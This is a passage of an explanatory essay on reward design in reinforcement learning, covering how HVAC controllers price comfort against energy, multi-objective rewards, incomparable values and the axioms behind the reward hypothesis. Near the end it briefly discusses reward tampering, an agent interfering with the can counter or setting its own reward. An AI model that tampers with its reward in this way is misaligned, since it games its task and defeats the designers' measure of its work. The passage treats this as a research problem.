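In the full formula, an occupancy variable (1 for an occupied room, 0 for an empty one) multiplies the fraction but not the −1 after it. The printed formula therefore gives an empty cold room the full penalty, although the paper's rule is that comfort does not count in empty rooms. This is presumably a misprint, but an agent trained on the printed formula would use energy to heat empty rooms.

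The dollar version also gives a room with twenty people twenty times the weight of a room with one, whereas the paper's comfort term averages over rooms and so weights every occupied room equally.

Dividing by the maximum makes the designer's price for comfort harder to see. *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (2026) gives default weights of 0.2 for comfort, 0.4 for energy cost and 0.4 for carbon. Suppose running everything at full power costs $50 per hour. Losing all comfort for an hour then lowers the reward by 0.2, and so does spending $25 on energy, since 0.4 × 25/50 = 0.2. Leaving carbon aside, the comfort of everyone in the building is worth $25 per hour, whether that means 5 people or 500, because the assumed value of their work cancels out. If the equipment cost twice as much to run at full power, the same weights would make comfort worth $50 per hour.

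Energy prices can also cancel out, because the paper divides the cost of the energy used by what full power would cost at the same moment. If an all-electric building uses half its maximum power, its energy term is −0.5 whether electricity costs 10 or 40 cents per kWh, so the agent has no reason to wait for cheaper hours. The carbon term has the same form. According to the documentation, it should teach the agent to shift toward renewable energy, but in an all-electric building it doesn't favor hours when electricity is cleaner. If a building also burns gas, prices and emissions still affect the balance between the two fuels. The dollar version doesn't have this problem.

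Few of the numbers in these formulas are direct measurements:

| Quantity | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Room temperature | Sensors |
| Energy use | Estimated from device readings and standard conversions |
| Maximum energy use | Ratings of the equipment |
| Energy prices and emission rates | Tables by hour or month |
| Number of occupants | A model with random arrivals and departures |
| Comfortable range | Setpoints chosen for the building |
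| Value of an hour's work, price of carbon | Chosen |
| Shape of the comfort curve, weights | Chosen |

Goldfeder and colleagues would rather detect occupants with motion sensors or badge swipes, but their first data set had no such records. They also leave out humidity, drafts and air quality. For air quality, they suggest either adding a term to the reward or setting a minimum flow of fresh air that the agent cannot override.

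They warn that a combined weight of about 0.6 or more on cost and carbon can backfire. In their simulations, the agent lowered the hot-water temperature to save gas immediately. The rooms then needed more air to stay warm, so the fans later used much more electricity. The default weights for cost and carbon add up to 0.8, which is in that range. Even so, *Quantifying the Energy Floor* reports that an agent trained with those weights ran a simulated building for $37.18 a day without violating the comfort limits. An agent that correctly predicted the fans' electricity use would not make this mistake at any weights, so the problem is at least partly in the learning.

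Goldfeder, Guerra Trigo and colleagues, in *Evaluating Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control Buildings Efficiently*, trained two kinds of agent in the simulator. Over two weeks in July, the agents had returns of −119.2 and −115.2, compared with −167.5 for the building's usual schedule. They were trained on those same two weeks, but they also beat the schedule in later periods from August to November. The returns don't show how much of the gain came from comfort and how much from energy. The usual schedule was also easy to beat, since even a fixed weekly schedule derived from one agent's actions did better.

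### Changing the weights

*Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents to heat a simulated building, using twelve comfort weights and a thirteenth that was much higher. It compared them with agents that treated comfort as a limit, and with model predictive control, which repeatedly plans ahead using a model of the building. At low weights, the best policy was not to heat at all, which led to 2,390 kelvin-hours of discomfort. As the weight rose, energy use rose and discomfort fell. Avoiding each further kelvin-hour took more energy than the last, as in the first example above, where the price rose from 24 to 53 cents.

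The effect of a given weight depended on the method. The planner started heating only at a weight between 0.07 and 0.11, while the learning agents started at lower weights. The planner looked just 24 hours ahead, which limited how far it could trade energy now against comfort later. Still, each method could reach nearly the same combination of energy and comfort at some weight. The weight therefore determines the trade-off between comfort and energy only for an agent that plans perfectly, and a designer who changes the algorithm may have to choose a new weight.

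The same is true of a designer who changes the building. *Building2Building* reports that performance is highly sensitive to the weights and that researchers often tune them by hand, because the scale of energy use depends on the equipment. It divides each term by a typical value so that one weight works for all buildings. As with Google's reward, this makes the numbers comparable, but the dollar price of a degree-hour then differs between buildings.

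Training an agent for every weight takes a lot of computation. *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025) instead trained agents at one setting, with a weight of 0.1 on energy and the rest on comfort, and then recalculated the finished policy's reward at other weights. In London and New York, the gain in comfort over the default controls was about equal to the increase in energy use, both measured in units of reward. In these cities, the policy therefore earns more reward than the default controls only if energy has less than about half the weight. The recalculation shows how this comparison depends on the weight, but not what an agent trained at another weight would do.

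*An environment-adaptive SAC-based HVAC control of single-zone residential and office buildings* (Wang, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2025) varies the weight on comfort, α, with the weather. The reward is α × comfort + (1 − α) × energy saving, and in winter α is close to 1 on very cold days and close to 0 on mild ones. With the published settings, α during working hours is about 0.993 when it is 0 °C outside and 0.007 when it is 10 °C. In two-week simulations of a Belgian house in winter and a Denver office during a period of high cooling demand, the method did better than a rule-based controller and other learning agents, and about as well as model predictive control.

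These weights cannot represent what people want. Relative to energy, comfort counts about 20,000 times as much at 0 °C as at 10 °C, although a cold room is just as unpleasant on either day. The difference is smaller in practice, because the energy term also includes a bonus for staying within the comfortable range. With a constant weight, the agent would still adapt to the weather, because heating a room takes less energy on a mild day and the agent would get more comfort for the same energy. The varying weight may well make learning easier, but it is then a training aid, like a reward for a subgoal, rather than a measure of how much comfort is worth.

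### Trials with real equipment

In *Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control*, Guo, Ham and colleagues (2025) tested an agent in a 60-square-meter mock office with six desks at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Heated mannequins took the place of workers, and the researchers released carbon dioxide to imitate their breathing. From 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., the reward for each step fell by 1 for each kWh the agent used and, to account for comfort, by 2.5 for each degree above 22.5 °C or below 21 °C. At night the reward depended only on energy use.

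The researchers chose 2.5 because energy use was usually at most 0.25 kWh per step and they wanted a comfort violation to count ten times as much, since comfort usually takes priority. The agent sent commands every 15 minutes, so with steps of that length, a one-degree deviation lasting an hour carries the same penalty as using 10 kWh. At $0.20 per kWh, that is $2 per degree-hour, nearly four times the price at which full cooling becomes the best choice in the first example. Occupants had no say in this price, and the same rule would have produced a higher one for a larger chiller.

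On mild days, the agent opened a damper to cool the room with outside air and used warmer water in the cooling system. Guo and colleagues compared 7 such days with 21 days under ordinary control rules, corrected for the weather, and estimated an energy saving of 16.8%. On hot days, the agent had hardly any advantage. In one case, the room became too warm and the agent did not lower the water temperature, so a separate safety program did it after an hour. The reward already penalized a warm room heavily, so a higher λ would probably not have helped. The researchers suspect that the agent was trained on too few hot days.

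In other trials, comfort was a constraint rather than part of the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live experiments that Luo and colleagues ran in 2022 on the cooling systems of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. The reward was minus the energy used in each five-minute step, and the agent had to satisfy separate comfort constraints. Compared with the operator's existing controls, it saved 9% on the campus and 13% in the commercial building, and it met the comfort constraints about as often. The designers did not need to price comfort, but someone still had to set the limits. The reward gives the agent no reason to make the building more comfortable than those limits require, even if doing so would cost only a few cents.

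Energy savings can also come from making occupants less comfortable. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, ran each method for a month in an occupied house in a cold climate. Compared with a constant temperature setting, the learning agent reduced the heat pump's energy use by 20.9% and model predictive control reduced it by 18.1%. The 95% confidence intervals, 2.6 to 38.3% and 4.4 to 30.9%, are much too wide to tell which method saved more. But the learning agent kept the house cooler, especially at first, and the occupants reported discomfort three times. If comfort is given a price, the occupants' discomfort offsets part of the 20.9% saving.

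### Where the price could come from

Engineers have measured comfort for decades. The most widely used index, the predicted mean vote, estimates how a group of people would rate a room on a scale from cold to hot, based on its temperature, humidity and air speed and on their clothing and activity. A second formula converts this rating into the percentage who would be dissatisfied. In *Designing a generalised reward for Building Energy Management Reinforcement Learning agents*, Mulero Martínez, Arregi Goikolea and colleagues note that building standards still use the index as their reference, while most also accept a newer model in which people adapt to the weather outside. An index improves the measure of discomfort but does not convert it into dollars. A designer who uses it to predict that 20% of the staff will be dissatisfied must still decide how much to spend to make it 10%. The index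 also needs more data, and *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* left it out because the test system lacked the sensors.

Comfort can be priced in dollars through its effect on productivity. Goldfeder and colleagues' paper on the Control Suite cites a 2006 analysis of office tasks in which performance improved as the temperature rose to 21–22 °C and declined above 23–24 °C. If a worker who produces $40 an hour lost 2% of that for each degree, a degree-hour would cost $0.80 per person, and cooling the room fully would pay off even for one worker. But this method puts no value on the comfort of people who are asleep, retired or visiting, or of someone who is miserable in a hot room but works just as fast. It also values the comfort of highly paid people more.

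Another approach is to watch what occupants do. *The adaptive house* describes a home in Colorado that learned what its inhabitants wanted from their adjustments to the heating and lighting, and weighed the cost of discomfort against the gas and electricity bills. Goldfeder and colleagues suggest something similar for offices, where a complaint of "too cold" would raise the heating setpoint slightly for a while. Adjustments show which direction people prefer, but not how much they would pay for it. Office workers can ask for another degree without paying for the extra energy, while others who are just as uncomfortable may be unable to reach the thermostat or unwilling to annoy a colleague.

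Sensors could help account for the preferences of people who never complain. Ihianle (2026), in *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention*, used body and room measurements to predict each person's thermal preference and trained controllers on the predictions. The controllers behaved differently for different people, as they should if preferences differ. However, the study did not regulate the temperature of a real room, and it rewarded the controllers for predicted comfort, which may not match how a person feels.

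Mulero Martínez and colleagues describe the weight on comfort as the price a user is willing to pay. This is closest to what λ means, and it lets the weight differ between households. They point out that a cost in dollars or euros would need constant adjustment for exchange rates, inflation and purchasing power, so they propose expressing it as a fraction of a country's output per person. The same bill then counts for more in a poorer country. Within a country, the user's weight still has to reflect household income. A poor tenant may accept 16 °C to save money for food, though the cold is as unpleasant for them as for a rich tenant. If λ is set to what each tenant will pay, the agent will keep the poor tenant's home colder.

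None of these methods settles what to do about Littman's passengers. Suppose one wants the car at 21 °C and the other at 25 °C, and the reward penalizes the sum of their deviations. The sum is 4 degrees at any temperature from 21 to 25 °C, so within that range only energy use affects the agent's choice. On a hot day the agent sets 25 °C, because that takes the least fuel, and one passenger bears all the discomfort. If the reward penalizes the sum of the squared deviations instead, the penalty is 16 at 25 °C but only 8 at 23 °C, so the agent chooses a temperature near 23 °C, or somewhat higher if fuel is expensive. A designer might square the deviations just because learning algorithms handle smooth curves better, but that choice also determines how the passengers share the discomfort.

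## Whether all aims can be put on one scale

A designer may be unable to put a price on comfort because they don't know what it is worth to the occupants, in which case more information would help. This does not threaten the reward hypothesis. If the occupants would always pay up to 40 cents per degree-hour, a reward with that price expresses their goal even if nobody has discovered the price yet. But comfort and money may also have no common unit, and for some pairs of options there may be no fact about which is better. Both of these difficulties can conflict with the axioms behind the Markov reward theorem.

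### Values without a common unit

In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, Chang calls two things incommensurable if no unit measures the value of both. The term goes back to the Pythagoreans, who found that no ratio of whole numbers relates the side of a square to its diagonal. The diagonal is still longer than the side, and values without a common unit can also be compared. In Chang's example, a person can spend a bonus on a car or give it to Oxfam. Perhaps no unit measures both the usefulness of a car and the fulfillment of a duty, but giving the money away may still be morally better.

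Von Neumann and Morgenstern constructed a common unit from preferences between gambles instead of assuming one in their axioms, so a person who denies that comfort and money share a unit may still satisfy every axiom. If no utility scale fits the person's preferences, those preferences must violate at least one axiom.

Suppose the music fan from the earlier example compares a balcony seat with a gamble between the front row and missing the concert. The fan prefers the balcony if the chance of the front row is 40%, and the gamble if the chance is 80%. Between 50% and 70%, the fan has no preference but isn't indifferent either, because adding a dollar to either option would not settle the choice. The fan can rank the three outcomes but not every gamble against the balcony, so the fan's preferences are not complete.

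Chang concludes that incommensurable values make expected utility theory and cost-benefit analysis crude heuristics at best. This is too strong for people whose preferences between gambles satisfy the axioms, but a designer can't assume that people's preferences do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* considers cases in which some amount of one good is better than any amount of another. Even this strong a priority can be compatible with measuring both goods on one scale. Suppose that curing a fatal disease is worth 3, relieving a first headache 1, a second headache 1/2, a third 1/4, and so on. The total for headaches always stays below 2, so curing the disease is worth more than relieving any number of them.

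### Options without a ranking

Two options are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. The best-known argument that such options exist is the small-improvement argument. *The possibility of parity* (Chang, 2002) applies it to a choice between a career in accounting and one in skydiving. Suppose that neither career seems better for a certain person, and that the accountant's salary is then raised by $500 a year. The improved accounting career is better than the original one, but it still doesn't seem better than skydiving. If accounting and skydiving had been equally good, any improvement to one would have made it better than the other. So they were not equally good, and neither was better.

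No utility function can represent someone who judges neither of two careers better, and still judges neither better when one pays $500 more. The function would have to give the two original careers the same number, so the extra $500 would make one better. The argument therefore casts doubt on completeness, the assumption that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good.

One reply is that the person doesn't know which career is better. Someone who wrongly believed that neither was better would behave the same way as someone who believed it correctly. A designer can partly test this by asking whether more information would settle the choice. If the person has tried both careers and still does not find the extra $500 decisive, ignorance is a less plausible explanation. Another reply is that "better" is vague, so it is indeterminate which career is better. That would avoid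 the conclusion that neither is better, but the designer still wouldn't know which career should get the higher reward.

Chang thinks such careers are comparable. Her chaining argument starts with a skydiving career so bad that accounting is clearly better, then improves it in tiny steps. She assumes that a small difference in one respect cannot make two comparable options incomparable. Accounting must therefore still be comparable to the good skydiving career at the end of the chain, although neither is better and they are not equal. She calls this fourth relation being "on a par". *Parity and Comparability* objects that her assumption may beg the question, because it leaves hardly any room for incomparability. This dispute makes no difference to the reward hypothesis, because options on a par violate completeness too.

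In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues apply Chang's work to rewards. They want to abandon the first two dogmas, which are that researchers focus on modeling environments rather than agents, and that they treat learning as the search for a solution, after which it can stop. They criticize the third, the reward hypothesis, less strongly and admit that it hardly deserves the name "dogma". But they ask what currency could measure both a walk on the beach and breakfast, and conclude that a reward can express goals only if those goals don't involve incomparable or incommensurable values.

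They are right about incomparability. For incommensurability, the conclusion holds only if the lack of a common unit also disrupts preferences between gambles. Chang also points out that things can be compared only in some respect. A stick can be longer than a billiard ball, but it cannot simply be greater. A designer's goal often supplies the respect in which to compare options. Breakfast and a walk may be incomparable as parts of a good life, but if a robot is meant to help a patient recover from surgery, there may be a clear reason for it to recommend one over the other.

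### Rules for combining several rewards

A designer who finds one number too restrictive could give each aim its own reward and add a rule for combining them. Suppose that there are k rewards, R₁ to Rₖ, so that each policy has k expected returns. The rule uses these returns to rank the policies. Skalse and Abate prove that if any Markov reward produces the same ranking in the same environment, then so does

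R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₖRₖ(s, a)

for some fixed weights. One Markov reward can therefore replace the rule only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum.

The proof uses the discounted action counts from which Abel, Dabney and colleagues calculated a policy's value. If two policies have the same return for each of the k rewards, the rule ranks them equally, so the replacement reward must give them the same value. Every return is a linear function of the counts, and a linear function that cannot change while k others stay fixed is a weighted sum of those k. Similarly, a grocery bill that is linear in what a customer buys and depends only on the numbers of apples and pears must be a price times the number of apples plus a price times the number of pears.

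Some sensible rules, such as judging each policy by its worst return, are not weighted sums. Suppose a car heater can warm either the front or the back seat each minute, and each passenger's return is the share of time their seat is warm. Always heating the front gives returns of 1 and 0, and always heating the back gives 0 and 1. Choosing at random each minute gives 0.5 and 0.5, which the worst-case rule ranks first. Under a weighted sum, the random policy's value is the average of the other two, so it can never rank above both.

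Another rule gives one aim strict priority, for example by ranking policies by safety and using speed only to break ties. If one policy scores 50 points more for speed than another but takes a rare risk that lowers its safety score by 0.01 points, this rule ranks the slower policy higher. A sum with a weight of 1,000 on safety ranks the faster one higher, because it subtracts 10 points for the risk and adds 50 for the speed. With any higher weight, the two rankings still differ if the risk is rare enough.

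A third rule counts how many aims reach a required level. If the required score is 10, scores of 4 and 9 are equally bad, and 10 and 50 are equally good. A weighted sum can treat 4 and 9 alike only by giving the score no weight, but then it also treats 9 and 10 alike. Skalse and Abate show that a weighted sum can match any of the three rules only in special cases, such as a worst-case rule under which the same reward is always the lowest.

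A designer who only needs the best policy to rank first often doesn't need a reward that ranks every policy correctly. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, a high enough weight on safety always makes the best policy under the priority rule optimal. But no weights make the random heater the only optimal policy.

The theorem resembles one about groups that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. He supposed that a group and each of its members have utility functions. If the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is, then its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. Skalse and Abate's theorem does not follow directly from his, because Harsanyi assumed finitely many outcomes and considered every gamble over them, whereas a policy can produce only some gambles.

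Harsanyi's theorem also applies to Littman's passengers. A car that meets his conditions must maximize a weighted sum of their utilities, but the theorem doesn't determine the weights. If only one seat can be warm for the whole trip, tossing a coin is no better by that sum than giving the seat to whichever passenger counts for more, although many people would find the coin fairer. A defender can count the fairness of the toss as part of the outcome, but then the group's utility no longer depends only on how warm each passenger is.

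### As cheap as possible, but never below this level

Many goals combine an aim with a limit. Bowling and colleagues give the example of a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. They then use an abstract example to show that a limit can violate independence. An agent chooses left or right twice, which gives four possible histories, and has to maximize one expected return while keeping another at or above zero.

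Suppose instead that a house must have an expected temperature of at least 18 °C and should otherwise save as much money as possible. Option A averages 19 °C and saves $1 a day. Option B averages 17 °C and saves $10. Option C keeps the house at 20 °C and saves nothing. The table shows what happens when a coin toss may replace A or B with C:

| Plan | Expected temperature | Expected saving | Within the limit? |
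|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 °C | $1.00 | Yes |
| B | 17 °C | $10.00 | No |
| Even chance of A or C | 19.5 °C | $0.50 | Yes |
| Even chance of B or C | 18.5 °C | $5.00 | Yes |

A is better than B because B breaks the limit. But an even chance of B or C is better than an even chance of A or C, because both mixtures keep to the limit and the one with B saves more. Mixing each option with C has reversed the preference, which violates the independence axiom.

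Bowling and colleagues add that limits can violate continuity. Their example treats the same history as allowed in one place and forbidden in another, but the house example avoids this inconsistency. Suppose option D averages exactly 18 °C and saves $5. D is better than A, and A is better than B. Mixing any chance of B into D lowers the expected temperature below 18 °C and makes the mixture worse than A, so no probability makes the mixture exactly as good as A.

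Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained problems do not always fit their notion of a goal. A defender of the axiom could say that the goal is incoherent. Suppose the homeowner plans to choose between B and C by tossing a fair coin, and the coin selects B. The owner now faces 17 °C for certain, which the limit forbids, and wants to switch to A. The plan required the owner to accept an outcome that they would reject once the coin selected it.

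One can also conclude that the independence axiom is too strong. The owner set a limit on the expected temperature before the toss, and the plan met that limit even if the coin then selects B. Similarly, a hospital that allows a 1% risk of a complication has still followed its rule when a complication occurs. Independence requires judging each possible outcome separately, but a limit on overall risk applies to all the outcomes together.

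The right verdict depends on what "never below this level" means. If the limit concerns the average temperature over a month, a warm day can make up for a cold one within a single history. The designer can then add the running average to the state and attach a finite penalty to breaking the limit, without violating independence. Because the penalty is finite, the agent will break the limit if doing so saves enough. If no saving can justify any risk of a breach, the goal violates continuity. Only a limit on expected values, like the one in the table, produces the reversal. Most heating limits don't restrict expected values, although limits on the probability of an accident do.

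A limit on expected values can also make it best to choose at random. If B and C were the only options, the cheapest plan would be to choose B with probability two-thirds and C with probability one-third, which averages 18 °C and saves about $6.67. A reward that values each degree at about $3.33 makes B and C equally good, so it can fail to enforce the limit because the agent has no reason to prefer this mixture to choosing B every day. At any other value per degree, the agent always chooses the same option.

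### "Scalar reward is not enough"

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) responds to the "reward-is-enough" hypothesis of Silver and colleagues. Vamplew and colleagues accept that maximizing a reward can produce intelligence, but argue that an agent should receive a vector, a list with a separate number for each aim. Silver and colleagues had written that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of aims, and that a general method is better than special ones. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted sums miss some good compromises, as in the cooling example, and that vectors are more general because a single reward is a list with one number.

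Their argument about changing preferences is more practical. If the agent from the cooling example learns only that an hour's total penalty was 1.65, it can't separate the electricity from the discomfort, so it has to learn again when the weight given to comfort changes. An agent that keeps separate totals can recalculate the value of every policy it has evaluated and switch immediately. It can also report the reasons for a choice, for example that a slower route halved the chance of hitting someone.

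Vamplew and colleagues also worry about safety. They compare the agent that earns a reward for each pebble to a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity to make paperclips. They would add rewards for safety and ethics, and let the agent ask for help when it faces an unfamiliar trade-off. Their example is a parrot loose in an automated factory, where the system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. If the system can't reach a responsible person, it may shut down. This would help when aims in the reward vector conflict, but it wouldn't protect against the designer forgetting to include an aim.

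In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, a later post about their work, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley consider combining the aims with a more complicated formula than a weighted sum. They warn that the agent may then receive all its reward at the end, which slows learning, and that its state must include the totals so far. The designer can avoid the delay by giving each change in the combined score as reward when it happens, as with the cautious robot's square root, but the state must still include the totals.

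They also distinguish between combining the scores for all aims within each run and then averaging over runs, and averaging each aim's score over runs and then combining the averages. Suppose the car heater chooses a seat by coin toss at the start of each trip and warms only that seat throughout. One passenger is cold on every trip, so the worst score is always 0. But over many trips each passenger averages 0.5, so the worst average is 0.5. A single reward with enough memory can express the first standard but not the second, because an expected sum of rewards cannot rank a coin toss above both of its outcomes. Which standard is better depends on whether a warm seat on a later trip can make up for a cold one today.

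Vamplew and his co-authors admit that their agents also turn the vector into a single number, using a utility function inside the agent. In scalar reinforcement learning, this happens before the agent receives the reward. Part of the dispute is therefore about engineering, because keeping the aims separate helps an agent adapt and explain its choices even if a weighted sum expresses the designer's goal perfectly.

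### Does having to choose imply a common scale?

The post reports that after a presentation on such methods in 2015, Sutton said "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". It does not give his reasons, but a natural argument is that a taxi cannot drive both fast and slowly. Whatever it does, it gives up some of one aim for another, so it must already have an exchange rate between them, and the designer might as well state it.

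A single choice between aims is not enough to show that an agent measures them on a common scale. If a taxi takes a route that is five minutes longer and slightly safer, this shows at most that it ranked that route first. It could have used a fixed rate for trading time against safety, a rule that puts safety first, or a limit on risk, or it could have chosen at random. A fixed rate would also predict whether the taxi would take the safer route if it were ten minutes longer. To find out whether the taxi has a common scale, an observer has to check whether its choices across many situations fit one rate, and they may not if it chose in one of the other ways.

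A defender can reply that an agent without a common scale will make choices that leave it worse off. Suppose someone who finds accounting and skydiving incomparable is offered an accounting job with an extra $500 a year. They swap it for a skydiving job, then swap that for the same accounting job without the extra $500. They consider neither swap a change for the worse, but they have lost $500 a year. This danger is real, but a common scale is not the only protection against it. The person can also refuse any option worse than one they have already given up, which requires remembering past options but not ranking accounting against skydiving.

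The argument also fails to distinguish the agent from the designer. An agent has to act, but the designer's goal may leave a choice open. A designer with no view on which of two routes is better may want the taxi to ask the passenger, or may not care which it takes. Writing a reward forces the designer to assign numbers anyway, and the agent will then give an arbitrary number the same weight as a carefully chosen one. So an agent must have some way of choosing because it has to act, but this doesn't show that the goal contained a common scale before the designer wrote one down.

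The difference matters when a system learns a reward from people's judgments. People usually compare two runs and say which is better. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) also let them answer that the runs are equally good or incomparable. Existing methods often discard comparisons that people can't decide, but Drago and colleagues treat them as evidence of a conflict between aims and use them to infer a vector of rewards.

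Their model gives each answer a score and makes answers with higher scores more likely. The score for "incomparable" rises as the differences between the runs become more uneven across aims. If one run is better by 10 for safety and worse by 1 for speed, then at one possible setting the score for preferring it is 4.5 and the score for "incomparable" is about 3.9, so a clear preference is more likely. If it is better by 10 and worse by 10, the scores are 0 and about 7.1, so "incomparable" is more likely. The model can thus distinguish a lopsided conflict from a balanced one, but learning becomes harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more aims, every model that meets their basic requirements has a mathematical property (non-convexity) that can make the best fit difficult to find. Their method also produces a set of policies that represent different compromises, and someone still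 has to pick one.

### A common currency in the brain

Animals must choose between food, water, rest and safety. Some neuroscientists think that the brain makes such choices by converting the values of different goods into a common currency. The main candidate region for this is the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the forehead and whose activity reflects the value of possible rewards. If this view is right, evolution has produced agents that work roughly as the reward hypothesis suggests.

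Vamplew and colleagues accept that a common scale for different aims may exist but argue that the relative values on it keep changing. For example, food is worth more to an animal when it is hungry, and water when it is thirsty. They also reject dopamine as a universal reward signal. The brain releases dopamine when a reward is better than expected, so it seems to signal the error in a prediction rather than the reward itself. Even the need for salt involves several signals, from taste, the gut and the concentration of the blood.

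The fact that the relative value of an animal's aims changes is a weak objection to putting them on one scale, because the state can include conditions such as hunger. A Markov reward can assign food a value of 10 when the animal is hungry and 1 when it is full. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Mani Hamidi and Terrence Deacon also criticize the reward hypothesis on biological grounds, but they accept that many drives can feed into one number and that their weights can depend on the animal's condition.

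Vamplew and colleagues have a better argument, based on timing. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days, and they conclude that one reward cannot combine them. Suppose that relief from pain is worth 10 and loses half its value with each step of delay, while a meal is worth 6 and loses a tenth. Relief is better if both are available now, but if both are two steps away, relief is worth 2.5 and the meal about 4.9. The animal therefore plans to eat, then chooses relief when both become available. According to Skalse and Abate, Pitis and two co-authors showed in 2022 that adding up rewards with different discount factors can make the best policy depend on how much time has passed, which no Markov reward on the original state can reproduce. But pain may be urgent because injuries get worse quickly, in which case one discount factor would be enough, as long as the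 state included the injury.

Hamidi and Deacon base their argument on the form of the drives. Body temperature and acidity have lethal limits, so an animal needs to keep them within bounds rather than maximize them. They describe an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk of death below a fixed limit. This limit constrains an expected value and can violate the independence axiom, as in the heated house example. Such an animal might do best by choosing at random whether to forage, with even odds.

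It is unclear whether real animals have such budgets. A lethal limit applies to each life separately, and an animal that freezes to death gains nothing from the fact that it might have stayed warm. A reward function can treat death as a state with no further rewards, and an animal maximizing it will accept a small risk of dying for enough food. To show that independence fails, researchers would have to observe animals reversing a preference when the same third option is mixed into both gambles. Hamidi and Deacon do not report such an experiment.

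They also argue that completeness fails for evolution as a whole, because grass and grasshoppers thrive in different niches and neither is a better solution to the problem of survival. This is a plausible case of incomparability, but it compares species, and an individual grasshopper may still be able to rank every meal it comes across.

Hamidi and Deacon cite recent experiments in which individual dopamine neurons responded to different features of a reward instead of all carrying the same signal, and other experiments that found several pathways from the body's internal sensors. They also cite simulations in which agents made up of competing "selves" did better in changing environments than agents with a single reward. These results support Vamplew and colleagues' claim that separate signals help an agent learn. But a brain could learn about salt, sugar and warmth separately and still add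 up their values when it has to decide, so the results do not rule out a single scale for making choices.

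## Who or what supplies the reward

After a designer has chosen a reward, something still has to compute it at every step and deliver it to the agent. In the standard theory, the environment does this. But a real office has no built-in way to reward an agent for collecting empty cans, so the reward must come from somewhere else.

### Facts and choices in one table

A Markov decision process can list its probabilities and its rewards separately, but Sutton and Barto's textbook combines them. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a single function gives the probability that each next state and each reward occur together:

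p(s′, r | s, a) = Pr(Sₜ₊₁ = s′, Rₜ₊₁ = r | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a)

For any state s and action a, these probabilities add up to 1. Summing them over all rewards gives the probability of each next state. Multiplying each probability by its reward, then summing over all rewards and next states, gives the expected reward R(s, a).

Suppose the can-collecting robot searches on a low battery. The battery lasts with probability 0.8, and in that case the robot finds one can half the time. The function then has three entries for this state and action:

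| Next state | Reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Battery low, can found | 1 | 0.4 |
| Battery low, no can | 0 | 0.4 |
| Battery high, after a rescue and a recharge | −3 | 0.2 |

The expected reward is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. An engineer could check the 0.2 probability by running many batteries down, but no test of the battery or the office could confirm the reward of −3, because a designer chose it. The table nevertheless presents both numbers as properties of the environment and doesn't mention the designer. The robot also learns about both in the same way, by acting and seeing what follows.

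### Where the agent ends

Sutton and Barto treat whatever the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, including an animal's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. They also place the computation of the reward outside the agent, because it "defines the task facing the agent" and so must be beyond its power to change at will. They add that animals and robots presumably compute their rewards inside their own bodies, so the boundary between agent and environment is not the surface of the body. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control rather than of its knowledge. An agent may know exactly how its reward depends on its actions and still find the task hard, as a person may understand how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it.

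Their reason is sound. If the robot could set its reward at will, it would always choose the highest number, and collecting cans would be no better than standing still. But the robot can still affect things that it can't set at will. It can't decide that its battery is full, for example, but searching drains the battery and recharging fills it. The environment consists of the things that the agent's actions may affect, including the can counter, so calling the counter part of the environment doesn't protect it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies when an agent would have a reason to interfere with its reward.

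The textbook leaves open exactly where the boundary between agent and environment lies. In one exercise, readers consider whether the actions in driving are pressing the pedals, applying force to the tires, twitching muscles or choosing a destination, and whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one answer. A complicated robot may contain several agents, with the decisions of one forming part of the state that another faces.

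### Scoring by the agent

Hal Daumé III, a language processing researcher, has argued that the world only changes state and that the agent assigns the reward. When a can drops into the robot's bin, the change in the world is that the can has moved. The reward of 1 exists only because a program on the robot adds one to a total.

Juechems and Summerfield describe a similar problem for animals in *Where does value come from?* and call it the "reward paradox". Nothing in nature assigns a number to each action the way a video game awards points for shooting monsters. Animals also have no obvious channel for rewards apart from their ordinary senses. The taste of an apple is an observation whose value the animal has to work out. A program that learns to play Ms. Pac-Man receives each change in the score directly as a reward, while a human player has to read the score off the screen and care about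 it.

A defender of the textbook could count the animal's body as part of the environment, so that an apple's reward depends on hunger, which is outside the agent. Juechems and Summerfield accept that this may work for hunger but find it harder to defend for moods and moral attitudes. A hamburger may be worth less to someone who is nervous before an exam, or to a committed vegetarian. By Sutton and Barto's rule, nervousness can still count as part of the environment, because people cannot switch it off at will. The vegetarian is harder to explain this way, because someone who gave up meat after thinking about animals changed the value of a hamburger by reasoning, and that reasoning seems to be part of the agent. If an agent's reasoning can change its rewards, the reward is not a fixed definition of its task.

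Juechems and Summerfield's alternative is to derive rewards from setpoints, the internal conditions that an animal tries to maintain. If θ is the animal's present condition, θ′ its condition after an action and θ* the setpoint, the reward is the reduction in distance:

reward = ‖θ* − θ‖ − ‖θ* − θ′‖

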